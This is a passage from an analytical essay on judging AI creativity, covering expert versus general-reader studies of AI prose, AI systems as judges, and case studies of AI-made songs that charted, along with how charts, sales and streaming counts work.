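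Averaging judges' scores can hide how many of them love a song. If two judges score a song 5 and two score it 1, its average is the same as that of a song all four score 3, but only the first song has admirers. Sales depend much more on how many people love a song than on how many dislike it, so a work could do badly with a panel and well with the public even if the panel's tastes were typical.

The benchmark includes no human-made works, so it can't show whether AI is as good as people. It is useful here as a caution against treating a single expert score as a fact about the work.

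### The same prose before experts and general readers

To find out whether experts and the public disagree, researchers need to show both groups the same works. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did so with literary prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They paid 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of a celebrated author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. For each passage, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen, and had no time limit.

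Chakrabarty and colleagues gave three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same instructions, a method they call in-context prompting. In a second test they used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen body of text. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into short passages, and had an AI model describe what happens in each. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the passages from their descriptions. They excluded the original passages that the human writers were imitating from the training data.

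Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage, both unlabelled. For quality, they chose the better written one. For fidelity, they also saw the real author's passage and chose whichever of the two was closer to its style. The 28 writers served as the expert judges, though none judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees took part through Prolific. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair, for a total of 10,920 judgements, 1,440 of them from experts.

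The results are odds ratios, and these need some care. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds ratio here compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one:

[p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ p] = [p ÷ (1 − p)]².

Squaring the odds makes preferences look larger than they are. An odds ratio of 1.87 means that readers chose the AI passage 58 per cent of the time, although it sounds like nearly two votes to one. The table gives both the odds ratios and the percentages. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the percentages for fine-tuning, and those for prompting are calculated from the formula.

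| Question and AI method | Experts: odds ratio | Experts choosing AI | Experts: kappa | General readers: odds ratio | General readers choosing AI | General readers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompting | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuning | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fidelity, prompting | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fidelity, fine-tuning | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

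When the AI was only prompted, experts chose the human passage as better written nearly three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards the AI's. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its passages, general readers by a wider margin.

Measured by kappa, experts agreed moderately or better about which passage in a given pair was better, while general readers hardly agreed at all. General readers favoured AI on average over thousands of judgements, but that average is a poor guide to what any one of them will like. After fine-tuning, the experts' kappa for quality was 0.67, although their overall preferences split 58 to 42. So they must have agreed that the AI passage was better in some pairs and the human passage in others, which is what one would expect if they were responding to the passages themselves and not to a general feeling about machines.

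A recognisable AI style seems to have put the experts off the prompted passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every text through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote something, and it flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The more AI-like a prompted passage scored, the less often experts chose it, an effect that was far weaker among general readers. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of the effect on experts.

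The study has several limitations. All three models date from 2024, so the experts' dislike of prompted prose is evidence only about that year's models. The experts' preference for fine-tuned AI rests on 270 judgements of 30 AI passages, one per author, and a different set of passages might have raised or lowered the 58 per cent result. The comparison was also uneven, because the fine-tuned models were trained on an author's complete works while the human writers had 20 samples.

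The study also tested imitation. Chakrabarty and colleagues reasonably argue that writing a good literary passage to a given outline still takes original choices of word and voice. But the fidelity question measured closeness to an existing author, which is nearly the opposite of originality, and readers were never asked which passage was more original. The fine-tuned models also got their voices from the writers whose books they were trained on. For the argument from hits, the study is strong evidence that readers choose AI prose for its qualities, but weak evidence that the machine supplied originality.

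The study's prompting result is its most useful for judging audience success. General readers are closer to the book-buying public than creative-writing graduates are, so a publisher who released the prompted passages might have found a willing market for work that experts thought clearly worse. The New York Times later ran a blind quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the quiz as support for their findings. Its readers chose to take part, however, and are no more a random sample of book buyers than Prolific's volunteers are.

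### Two kinds of reader

Some researchers have recently let the public define quality. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing*, Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2024) had 68 management students rate short film synopses, half written by humans and half by BART, a small AI model. They described their standard as "a popularity criterion", meaning whether target readers enjoy the synopses, rather than the standards of critics. In the blind version, which 21 of the students took, the AI synopses averaged 2.11 on a scale from 0 to 4 and the human ones 1.85. The human synopses scored slightly higher on creativity alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

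The study measured popularity by questionnaire, not by purchases. Even so, the researchers concluded that if a small model could already beat ordinary human writers by this standard, popularity alone might no longer be enough to evaluate creative writing. That conclusion still holds.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) asked why studies of AI fiction kept contradicting each other. They combined five existing collections, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in all, and measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, changes in emotional tone, and how predictable a language model found the text. For each reader, they trained a separate program to predict, from those features alone, which of two stories that reader would prefer. They then grouped the readers by the features their programs relied on.

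The readers were sorted into two groups. One gave most weight to the surface of the prose, such as sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other cared more about how themes developed, how sentence rhythm varied, and how feeling rose and fell. The sorting used no information about readers' backgrounds, but the first group contained mostly general readers and the second mostly critics and professional writers. Literature students were in both.

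Readers in the collections differed greatly in how often they favoured AI stories:

| Readers | Human stories came from | AI stories favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Management students | Ordinary film synopses | 58% |
| Literature students | Five writers answering one prompt | 23% |
| Literary critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | 13% |
| Critics and professional writers | *The New Yorker* | 2% |

The human competition in this table gets harder as the readers get more expert, so the table does not isolate the effect of expertise. The readers who favoured AI least were comparing it with stories from *The New Yorker*, and those who favoured it most were comparing it with film synopses. The AI models also differed, as did the texts from which each reader's program learned. Marco and colleagues do not claim that expertise causes the difference, and they call the line between expert and non-expert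 approximate. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, experts and non-experts judged the same pairs, and they still disagreed about prompted AI. Together the two studies make a good case that trained readers look for different things in prose.

Experts and general audiences may not disagree in the same way about pictures. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), people who respond more strongly to art gave higher creativity scores overall than people who respond less, but the two groups ranked the kinds of human and AI images similarly. This is only a hint, because responding strongly to art is not the same as being trained in it.

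### How far to trust the experts

A panel's reliability depends on its consistency as well as its size, so three experts per pair can be more reliable than 19 general readers. For choices between two options, kappa can serve as a rough estimate of a single judge's reliability in the averaging formula. Three experts with a kappa of 0.41 then give a joint verdict with a reliability of about 0.68, which would take about 24 general readers with a kappa of 0.08 to match. The smaller panel is a good substitute only if the experts agree for the right reasons.

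The experts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study may agree because they had similar training. All of them lived in the United States and came through its creative-writing programmes, and they may share a taste for the prose those programmes teach. They were also judging their fellow students' work against a machine that many writers see as a threat. Agreement statistics cannot show whether the experts agreed because of good judgement or shared training. However, the same experts came to prefer the AI passages when those passages improved, which counts against simple prejudice. Chakrabarty and colleagues also point out that 17 of the 20 young novelists on *The New Yorker*'s 2010 list of writers to watch had a degree from such a programme. Even if the programmes shaped the experts' taste, people with that taste write, and often select, much American literary fiction. On Csikszentmihalyi's view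 of creativity, that makes them the right judges.

Experts from different backgrounds seem to differ more. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) gave six anonymous, human-written microfictions (stories of at most 300 words) to five literary scholars at universities in Mexico, France and the United States. The scholars rated the two stories by a well-known author highest, which suggests that they could recognise skill without knowing who wrote the stories. But a beginner's story scored within about a tenth of a point of one of those two on a five-point scale, and the scholars' scores for the same story often varied widely.

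Expert judgement may also be too conservative. Experts know the rules of an art and may mark down work that breaks them, as critics did with Van Gogh. Amabile's method could make this worse because it requires judges to agree. Very strange works are the most likely to split a panel, and if too many do, researchers will conclude that the measurement has failed. The method is therefore better at finding creativity that experts already know how to recognise than at finding the transformational kind. General readers would not obviously do better. In *The Reader is the Metric*, experts favoured stories whose neighbouring sentences were less closely linked in meaning, while general readers tended to prefer prose that was easy to read.

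Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues think the greater danger is trusting inexperienced readers. They criticise a 2024 study in which people preferred AI poems to those of famous poets, on the grounds that about 90 per cent of the participants seldom read poetry. They argue that readers help to make a poem's meaning, and that those with little literary experience will favour what is clear at first sight. This is a good reason not to treat such a preference as proof of literary merit. The preference still matters, though, because people who seldom read poetry are most of the audience that a popular poem would need.

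A single short excerpt is a harder problem for both groups. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that 450 words are enough to show a writer's voice and that people also build novels piece by piece. That may be true of style, but nobody can judge a plot from one page. An excerpt also conceals repetition. Singla and colleagues describe research showing that AI models tend to produce similar work across attempts and across models. A reader may find the central image of one passage fresh, and would notice that it keeps coming back only after seeing fifty. An expert panel could deal with this by judging a whole collection from each writer and rating originality separately from quality.

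### AI systems as judges

Experts are slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask AI models to rate creative work. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether an AI judge rates stories as people do. The study used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human raters and an AI judge scored all 200, without labels, on 11 qualities such as novelty, surprise and value.

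The human raters saw little difference between the AI and human stories. They scored the AI stories significantly higher for authenticity and elaboration, but the gaps on the other nine qualities could be due to chance. The AI judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every one of them full marks for originality and creativity. It was also of little use for ranking the human stories. Its scores for surprise had almost no relation to the human raters' scores (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match), and its best result, for elaboration, was 0.31. Tutone and colleagues used a single open model as the judge, so other models may do better.

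Using several AI judges makes the scores more consistent but does not make them correct. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) averaged the ratings of three AI models, and the reliability of the average ranged from 0.48 to 0.67, depending on which quality they were rating. One of the researchers also rated 60 of the items without seeing the AI scores. Even where all three models agreed, the researcher agreed with them only 75 per cent of the time.

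## AI songs that reached large audiences

In blind tests and expert panels, researchers choose the works and recruit the judges. On the open market, an AI song competes with everything else people could play, and nobody pays them to listen to the end. Several AI acts have still found audiences of about a million people or more. To use their success as evidence, one needs to know how much of the music AI made, what listeners were told, and how well the songs did. Most of the answers come from journalists, who often had to rely on people with a stake in the answers.

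### "Rubberz"

Fenix Flexin is a founding member of Shoreline Mafia, a Los Angeles rap group that had a run of regional success a few years ago. *How Do You Define An 'AI Song?'* (Gee, 2026) describes the group's usual songs as gritty and flashy, with ominous synthesisers. On 5 June 2026 the independent label Empire released Fenix's single "Rubberz", a 1980s-style synth-pop song with a British-accented lead vocal. Within three weeks it was gaining millions of streams and YouTube views. It later peaked at No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, according to Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts*, a column published after Fenix had stopped denying that AI was involved.

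Fenix posted snippets of the song before its release, and some listeners suspected it was AI. When an interviewer asked him about this on 2 June, he did not deny it, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026). He said he understood the suspicion because the music was so different from what people expected of him, and that he had grown up hearing his father play such songs. After the release, he denied in the comments on a performance video that the song was AI. He appeared to be lip-syncing in the video. XXL's *Fenix Flexin's Viral Song 'Rubberz' Has People Convinced It's AI* quotes one commenter who promised him "all his flowers" if he could prove in a real live performance that the voice was his.

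In late July the hip-hop producer Medasin posted a detailed argument that a music generator called Treblo had made all of "Rubberz". Stereogum reported that he showed how easily Treblo could reproduce the song's vocal style and how it kept returning to the song's lyrical motifs. One of the song's audio snippets also had "Sonauto", Treblo's former name, in its file name. Fenix responded by posting the song's stems, the separate recordings of vocals, drums and other parts that a producer normally has after making a track. Medasin pointed out that software can split any finished recording into stems, and Fenix eventually deleted his video.

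Treblo then released a tool for detecting songs made with its own software, which rated "Rubberz" "Very likely Treblo" when Stereogum uploaded it. The company says the tool wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 songs. In Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave 'Rubberz' its bounce*, Treblo co-founder Ryan Tremblay said the software had probably generated the entire track.

A few days later Fenix changed his position, though by less than some headlines implied. He told a fan on Instagram that he had never denied using AI: "I said it had nun to do with the recording process". He also wrote, "I didn't even know what da app was till we mixed it". *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* (Catlin, 2026) rightly treats this as an admission after months of denial, but his statements do not establish how much of the song was AI. If AI had no part in the recording, most of what listeners hear should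 be human. Medasin, by contrast, believed the stems were Treblo's output with some of Fenix's real vocals layered on top to make it look authentic.

The evidence favours Medasin, because his demonstrations, the file name and the detection tool all point to Treblo. However, even a perfect detection tool could show only that the audio came from the generator, not who wrote the prompt, whether that person supplied any of the lyrics, or how many other versions they rejected. Tremblay also has a commercial reason to claim a hit for his software, just as Fenix has a reason to claim it for himself.

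The early praise for the song is useful because it came from people who thought it was Fenix's work. HotNewHipHop called "Rubberz" "one of the year's most welcome surprises", and liked its melody, its vocal performance and the comic contrast between Fenix's boasting and the more emotional lines. If Treblo made the voice and the tune, the reviewer was praising the machine's work without knowing it, as a judge in a blind test might. The contrast is harder to credit to the machine, because much of the joke is that a Los Angeles rapper appears to be crooning in a British accent, and people decided to release the song under his name. Defector's columnist dislikes the record but thinks its amusing incongruity helped it catch people's attention.

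The same columnist hears "Hollywood", a song on the rapper Future's latest album, as an imitation of "Rubberz" made without AI. That is one critic's opinion, and Future may have had other influences in mind. But if established musicians are copying the sound, they are accepting it in something like the way a field does in Csikszentmihalyi's theory, and on his view that would be better evidence of creativity than the number of streams.

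The suspicions about "Rubberz" are compatible with the blind tests, in which listeners who compared random pairs of songs did no better than guessing. People in a blind test have only the sound to go on, whereas Fenix's fans knew his voice and his earlier songs. They would have found the British accent strange however natural it sounded, and the same recording by an unknown band from Manchester might have aroused no suspicion. Euronews' *You can smell the wires* (2026) concluded from this one song that fans and artists can definitely tell when music is AI-generated, but it is unclear what share of the song's millions of listeners had any doubts, since those who did were more likely to comment. "Rubberz" is also famous partly because people suspected it. AI songs that nobody suspects do not make the news, so a list of exposed songs makes listeners look better at detection than they are.

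Neither Catlin nor Defector gives streaming figures for the weeks before and after the admission, so it is unclear whether people listened less afterward. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because the argument had been going on for two months and many listeners had probably made up their minds. A song released in early June would also often be losing listeners by late August, even without the admission.

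### "Like a Prayer"

An Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" has had a longer run near the top of a chart. According to Rock 102's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026), an Associated Press story that does not name the producer, AI generated the vocals and drums. The track peaked at No. 2 in May 2026 on an Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) chart. It was still fourth in late August, after 16 weeks in the top 20 and a few days before new ARIA rules requiring a human lead vocal took effect. The story calls the chart the "top 20 Australian singles chart", which may mean ARIA's separate chart for Australian artists. If so, the track was competing with far fewer songs.

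The most important human contribution here is the original song. Madonna and Patrick Leonard wrote the melody, chords and words of "Like a Prayer", a worldwide hit for Madonna in 1989 that millions of people already knew when they first heard the new version. The producer chose the song and presumably decided how to rework it. The story does not describe those decisions or what listeners were told when the track came out, although by August people were publicly debating the use of AI.

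A cover's success is poor evidence that the new version is creative, because the song would bring in listeners even if the new version added very little. Covers can still be highly creative, as when Aretha Franklin recorded Otis Redding's "Respect" in 1967. She turned a man's demand into a woman's and added the hook most people now remember, which spells out the title.

Comparing this track with human-sung dance versions of equally famous songs would show what the AI contributed, but nobody seems to have done this. If a tenth of the human-sung versions with similar promotion reached the top five, one AI version doing so would be unremarkable, but five out of ten AI versions would suggest that the generated vocals were adding something.

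The track's success is better evidence for a more modest claim, that a generated voice was good enough for the people who kept playing the song over a whole summer. Short blind tests could not have established this. The song itself was already popular, so only the performance and the arrangement were new, and neither put listeners off. If people had been listening mainly out of curiosity about the AI vocals, the track would probably have fallen steeply after its peak, but it was only two places lower about three months later. This isn't proof, because playlists and radio can keep a familiar tune popular for a long time.

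### Breaking Rust

In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart, which counts paid downloads and can be topped with few sales. Moderelli (2025), in *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart*, found the song run-of-the-mill, with its blues-moan opening, stomp-claps and mud-stained jeans, and wrote that it sounds familiar "by design". If he is right, the song is not evidence of machine creativity because it lacks originality, even if every buyer loved it.

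Breaking Rust's streaming figures are stronger evidence of its audience than its chart position. In March 2026, a student newspaper reported that another of its songs, "Livin' on Borrowed Time", had more than 22 million streams on Spotify and more than 21 million on YouTube (LaSalle Falconer, *The true cost of AI generated music*, 2026). The song that made headlines by topping a chart may therefore not have been its most popular.

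Josh Antonuccio, a music-industry specialist at Ohio University, told Semancik (2025), in *Your new favorite band may be AI*, that a third of the songs on the same country sales chart in one week were AI-generated, including those at numbers one and three. That makes it less likely that "Walk My Walk" was a fluke. AI could have become good at country music, or people who release AI songs could have noticed that this chart was easy to enter. The chart alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

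Very little is known about who made Breaking Rust's songs. The publishing data name Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as the songwriter, and Moderelli found the same name on another project, Defbeatsai, but could trace it no further. The credit doesn't show whether somebody wrote every word and spent weeks on the arrangement or typed a sentence into a generator. Moderelli easily identified the act as AI by the time it topped the chart, but it is less clear what earlier listeners knew.

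### The Velvet Sundown

The Velvet Sundown is the clearest case of a large audience unknowingly listening to AI. The supposed psychedelic folk band appeared in June 2025 and turned up on popular Spotify playlists. Semancik reports that it had nearly a million monthly listeners before its use of AI was revealed. Its creators first claimed that real people had made the music, and later described the project as "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction".

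As with Fenix, much of the suspicion came from what people knew about the act, not just its sound. The band had given no interviews and had no social media presence or recordings of live performances, which is odd for a group with that many listeners. Few people would have looked for these if the band had remained obscure, so its popularity helped expose it.

As evidence of machine creativity, this case has an advantage over the others. The band had no famous singer or song, and its first listeners could not have been drawn by the knowledge that AI had made the music, because they had been told the opposite. As suspicion spread, some people probably did listen to see whether they could tell. The evidence is weakened by the role of playlists, since a song on a popular playlist reaches many people who did not ask for it. Some of them will have saved the songs or looked for more, but a count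 of monthly listeners does not separate them from people who let one track play while cooking.

People can also play a song by mistake. The University of Wisconsin–Madison gives the example of an unknown artist called Mr. Morale, who had a single demo on Spotify in May 2022. When Kendrick Lamar released *Mr. Morale & the Big Steppers*, millions of people searched for the album and played the demo instead. Nobody has suggested that this happened to the Velvet Sundown, but a count of a million listeners can include many who meant to play something else.

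The phrase "human creative direction" is vague. It could mean anything from writing the lyrics to approving the band's name, and the people who used it had just admitted that their earlier account was false. The claim is probably true in some sense, since someone had to decide to create a psychedelic folk band, invent its members and release its music.

### Xania Monet

Xania Monet is a fictional singer, and Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a songwriter from Mississippi, has been open about creating her. Jones is credited with the lyrics, while AI provides the singing voice and the music. She told *CBS Mornings* that "Xania is an extension of me" and that she sees Xania as a real person.

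Monet's "How Was I Supposed to Know?" reached No. 1 on Billboard's R&B Digital Song Sales chart, and she also appeared on the Hot Gospel Songs, Hot R&B Songs and Emerging Artists charts, according to Moderelli. In 2025 she became the first AI artist on a Billboard radio chart, and by the summer of 2026 she had more than half a million listeners on Spotify, according to Complex's *Fenix Flexin shuts down claims that AI was used for Rubberz*. Hallwood Media, run by former Geffen Records president Neil Jacobson, signed the act in a multimillion-dollar deal.

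The radio chart and the record deal matter because radio stations and labels are among the gatekeepers who, according to the field view, decide what counts as creative. The Velvet Sundown had listeners, but professionals have accepted Xania Monet knowing that the voice was artificial. Their reasons are less certain. A label might sign the act because its executives admired the music, because a first AI star would bring publicity, or because they thought Jones was a good songwriter who had found an unusual way to record her songs.

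If listeners mostly love Jones's lyrics, the song's success is mainly hers, and the machine is an accompanist. If they mostly love the voice or the melody, the machine deserves more of the credit. Researchers could test this by recording the same lyrics with several human singers and composers and playing all the versions to people who don't know the original. If the human versions did equally well, the AI's particular contribution would matter little to the song's appeal. If the AI version consistently did better, Jones's lyrics could not explain the difference, because every version would share them.

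### The machine's share

Tremblay told reporters that someone had apparently used Treblo to "find a sound that millions of people connected with". Supporters of machine creativity reasonably read all these cases this way. The songs belong to very different genres. The Velvet Sundown's first listeners believed they were hearing people, and many of Xania Monet's must have known they were not, yet both acts built audiences. A famous name helped "Rubberz" and "Like a Prayer", but Breaking Rust and the Velvet Sundown had no such help. No single outside cause explains all five successes, and some of those millions almost certainly just liked what they heard.

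But each case has its own outside cause, and liking a song does not settle who deserves credit for it. Tremblay implies as much with the word "find", which describes a person searching with a tool. The table compares what AI and people did in each case.

| Case | Made by AI | Made by people | What audiences were told | Measured success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rubberz" | Probably most of the recording | Some vocals, in Medasin's view; prompts and lyrics unknown | Not AI, until August 2026 | No. 58, Billboard Hot 100 | Stereogum; Catlin |
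| "Like a Prayer" version | Vocals and drums | The original song; the rest of the production is undescribed | Unclear at release | No. 2 on an ARIA singles chart | Rock 102 |
| Breaking Rust | The recordings | One named songwriter, role unknown | Unclear at first | No. 1, Country Digital Song Sales | Moderelli |
| The Velvet Sundown | The recordings and the band's image | "Creative direction", unspecified | Real people, then a synthetic project | Nearly 1 million monthly listeners | Semancik |
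| Xania Monet | Voice and musical setting | Lyrics | An AI avatar of a named songwriter | No. 1, R&B Digital Song Sales | Moderelli |

The makers in the five cases have not published their prompts, the versions they rejected or a full account of their editing. The South Korean ballad "The Adult I Dreamed Of" is better documented, and the human contribution to it was large, but that doesn't mean the same is true of the others. People who admit to using AI have reason to emphasise their own work, and those who hide it are unlikely to describe their prompts.

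Prompting is the easiest human contribution to underestimate. A person who asks for "a sad country song" might release the result as an AI song, and so might a person who supplies complete lyrics and describes the arrangement section by section. The first leaves nearly every decision to the generator, while the second makes many of the decisions that songwriters make.

Choosing among outputs can matter just as much, and its effect can be estimated. Suppose that the songs a generator makes from one prompt vary in appeal along a bell curve. The best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.25, which is better than roughly 99 per cent of the generator's songs. A real person will not always pick the best one. If r is the correlation between that person's judgement and the public's taste, the expected gain from choosing is

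gain = r × (expected best of n),

so somebody with r = 0.5 who listens to 50 versions gains about 1.1 standard deviations. That is still enough to turn an average output into one that beats about 87 per cent of the others.

A hit could therefore come from a generator whose typical song is dull, if someone with a good ear searched patiently through its output. The machine still contributes to the hit, because the person only chooses among the 50 songs and doesn't improve any of them.

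Selection also happens on a larger scale, before the public has heard of any of these acts. Antonuccio estimated in 2025 that AI music generators were producing more than ten songs a second, or over 860,000 a day. By that November, Billboard had identified at least six AI or AI-assisted songs on its charts, though it warned that the real number could be higher. The famous cases are the ones that succeeded after a very large number of people had generated songs, picked their favourites and released them.

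The generator companies could answer some of these questions from their account records, if they keep them. The records would show what the user typed, how many versions they made and which one they downloaded. Comparing that version with the released recording would show any later editing. Tremblay's statement that someone "appears to have used" Treblo for "Rubberz" suggests that he inferred this from the sound without looking up the account, or that he did not want to discuss it.

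## What charts, sales and stream counts record

"Rubberz" peaked at No. 58 on the Hot 100 and "Walk My Walk" at No. 1 on Country Digital Song Sales, but "Rubberz" almost certainly had the larger audience in its best week. The two charts count different things. A chart's compilers decide which kinds of listening to count, how much weight to give each and which songs are eligible, and those decisions can affect a song's position as much as the song itself does.

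### How compilers build a chart

Under ARIA's code of practice (2026), streaming services and shops send in files of their plays and sales each week. ARIA looks for odd patterns and asks for explanations, such as a singer's appearance in one of the shops. If it gets no adequate explanation, it discards the odd data or the whole file. It then converts streams into an equivalent number of sales and ranks the totals. ARIA calls the results an approximation, partly because its data come from a sample of shops and services. For most of its charts, it tracks a song only if the label or artist asks it to, so any other song is missing however many people play it.

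In simplified form, the sum is

score = sales + (paid streams ÷ a) + (free streams ÷ b),

where a streams by paying subscribers, or b streams on a free service with advertisements, count as one sale. The values of a and b can decide which song wins. Hypebeast's *Billboard Changes Chart Rules to Give Paid Streaming More Power* (2025) reported that from January 2026 Billboard would treat 2.5 free streams as worth one paid stream, where it had previously required three. Suppose song A gets 7 million paid streams in a week and song B gets 20 million free ones. At three to one, B's streams are worth about 6.7 million paid streams and A ranks higher. At 2.5 to one they are worth 8 million and B ranks higher, although nobody has listened to anything different.

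YouTube thought the new ratio still undervalued free listening, and announced that it would stop supplying data to Billboard from 16 January 2026. Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* objected that charts without YouTube would be less representative of what people play. The views that "Rubberz" collected on YouTube the following summer presumably did not count toward its chart position.

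The Hot 100 also counts radio airplay, which Billboard measures in audience impressions. These are estimates of how many people were listening each time a station played a song. Billboard's *Country Update* (2025) reports that "Cowgirl" by the band Parmalee topped the separate Country Airplay chart that December. Stations played it 6,880 times in a week for 27.2 million impressions, or about 4,000 people per play. None of those people picked the song, and some had probably tuned in for something else, such as the traffic news. Airplay therefore mostly measures exposure, although stations have a reason to play what their listeners like.

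Billboard also limits how long songs can stay on the Hot 100, where streaming and radio can keep an old hit for more than a year. It tightened those limits in October 2025. According to Alabama Public Radio's *After months of the same songs on the Hot 100* (2025), a song now leaves the chart if it falls below No. 50 after 20 weeks, No. 25 after 26 weeks, No. 10 after 52 weeks or No. 5 after 78 weeks, with occasional exceptions. Some older songs with more listeners may therefore have been ineligible when "Rubberz" reached No. 58.

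Country Digital Song Sales counts only paid downloads, while Billboard describes its main country chart, Hot Country Songs, as a blend of airplay, sales and streaming. In June 2026 a new Taylor Swift song entered Hot Country Songs at No. 1 with 27.2 million streams, 46.7 million airplay impressions and 87,000 sales in a week, according to Billboard's *Country Update* (2026). The same issue lists a song that made the top ten of the download chart with only 4,000 sales.

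### How many sales make a No. 1

Reports of how many downloads it takes to top the country download chart range from about 1,000 to 3,000. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) gives the low figure as the number needed to appear on the chart at all. Consistent with this, Billboard reported in May 2026 that Miranda Lambert's "Crisco" had entered at No. 13 with 1,000 downloads sold.

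Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) mentions estimates of around 3,000 sales for "Walk My Walk". Particle.news' *AI-Made 'Walk My Walk' Holds No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Sales* gives roughly 2,500 and attributes the figure to Luminate, which supplies Billboard's data. Both numbers are second-hand, but Billboard's figures for other songs make them plausible. In the summer of 2025, "Miami" by Morgan Wallen, Lil Wayne and Rick Ross reached No. 1 with 4,000 sales, after a remix raised its weekly total by 2,738 per cent. The best-selling country download of that year, Shaboozey's "A Bar Song (Tipsy)", sold 126,000 copies, or about 2,400 a week. A song that sold 2,500 or 3,000 in a quiet week could easily have come first.

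Country downloads used to sell much better. "A Bar Song" was the top seller of 2024, with 480,000 copies, and a Toby Keith song led the weekly sales chart in October 2023 with 13,000. Most listeners have moved to streaming, so the few people who still buy downloads now decide which song is No. 1 on that chart.

If each buyer bought one copy, 3,000 sales would mean roughly one American in 110,000 bought "Walk My Walk" that week. A purchase is a stronger sign of liking than a stream, because the buyer paid to keep the song. But at around a dollar a download, anybody could buy the top position for about $3,000. There is no evidence that anyone did this for Breaking Rust, and the act's tens of millions of streams suggest a real audience. The No. 1 position alone, however, isn't enough to rule out bulk buying.

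### Uploads, streams and fraud

Deezer can detect AI music from the sound of a recording, so it can publish figures that other streaming services don't have or don't release. In April 2026 it said that AI-generated tracks made up 44 per cent of daily uploads but less than 3 per cent of streams (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*). By June it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Music Business Worldwide, *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*). In October, Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* put AI's share of streams at 1 to 3 per cent and said that up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 had been fraudulent.

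Dividing AI music's share of streams by its share of uploads can exaggerate how much less people like AI songs than human ones, because the share of uploads covers only new arrivals, whereas the share of streams covers everything people play, including older music. Suppose, for illustration, that music uploaded in the past year gets a tenth of all streams, and that AI tracks make up 40 per cent of that new music and get 2 per cent of all streams. Dividing the shares makes the average AI track look about 33 times less popular than the average human one. However, AI tracks compete for listeners mainly with other new tracks, and they get a fifth of the streams that go to new music. On that comparison, the average AI track gets a little over a third as many plays as the average new human track.

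The real split between new and old music on Deezer may be quite different, so these figures only illustrate how large the error could be. AI's share of uploads has also been rising, so its share over a whole year is lower than the latest monthly figure. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which reduces their audience regardless of their quality.

Fraud makes AI music look more popular than it is. Most of the fake plays probably come from bots. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services share out royalties in proportion to streams, so a person who uploads tracks and has bots play them takes some of the money that real musicians would have earned. Deezer says it doesn't pay for the fraudulent streams it finds. If AI music gets 1 to 3 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those are fake, genuine listening to it makes up only 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. This estimate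 is probably too low, because 85 per cent was the upper limit for 2025 and the share of streams is from 2026.

These figures are a poor guide to whether a particular AI hit is genuine. Generators are useful to fraudsters because they supply large numbers of cheap tracks. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but the same number spread over ten thousand songs might not. This kind of fraud produces very few hits, because the fraudsters don't want any one song to stand out. Faking a chart entry would require concentrating the plays on one song, which is the kind of abnormal pattern ARIA checks for.

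### The best of many attempts

Even a genuine hit is hard to interpret without knowing how many songs its source has made. The more songs there are, the more appealing the best one tends to be, though the gain grows more and more slowly. If the appeal of songs follows a bell curve, the best of 50 lies on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9.

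Compare 1,000 songs by human writers with a million by a generator whose average song is a full standard deviation worse. About 84 per cent of the human songs would beat the generator's average one. Count as a hit any song more than 3.5 standard deviations above the human average:

| | Human writers | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average song | 0 | −1 |
| Expected best song | 3.2 | 3.9 |
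| Chance that any one song is a hit | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 294,000 |
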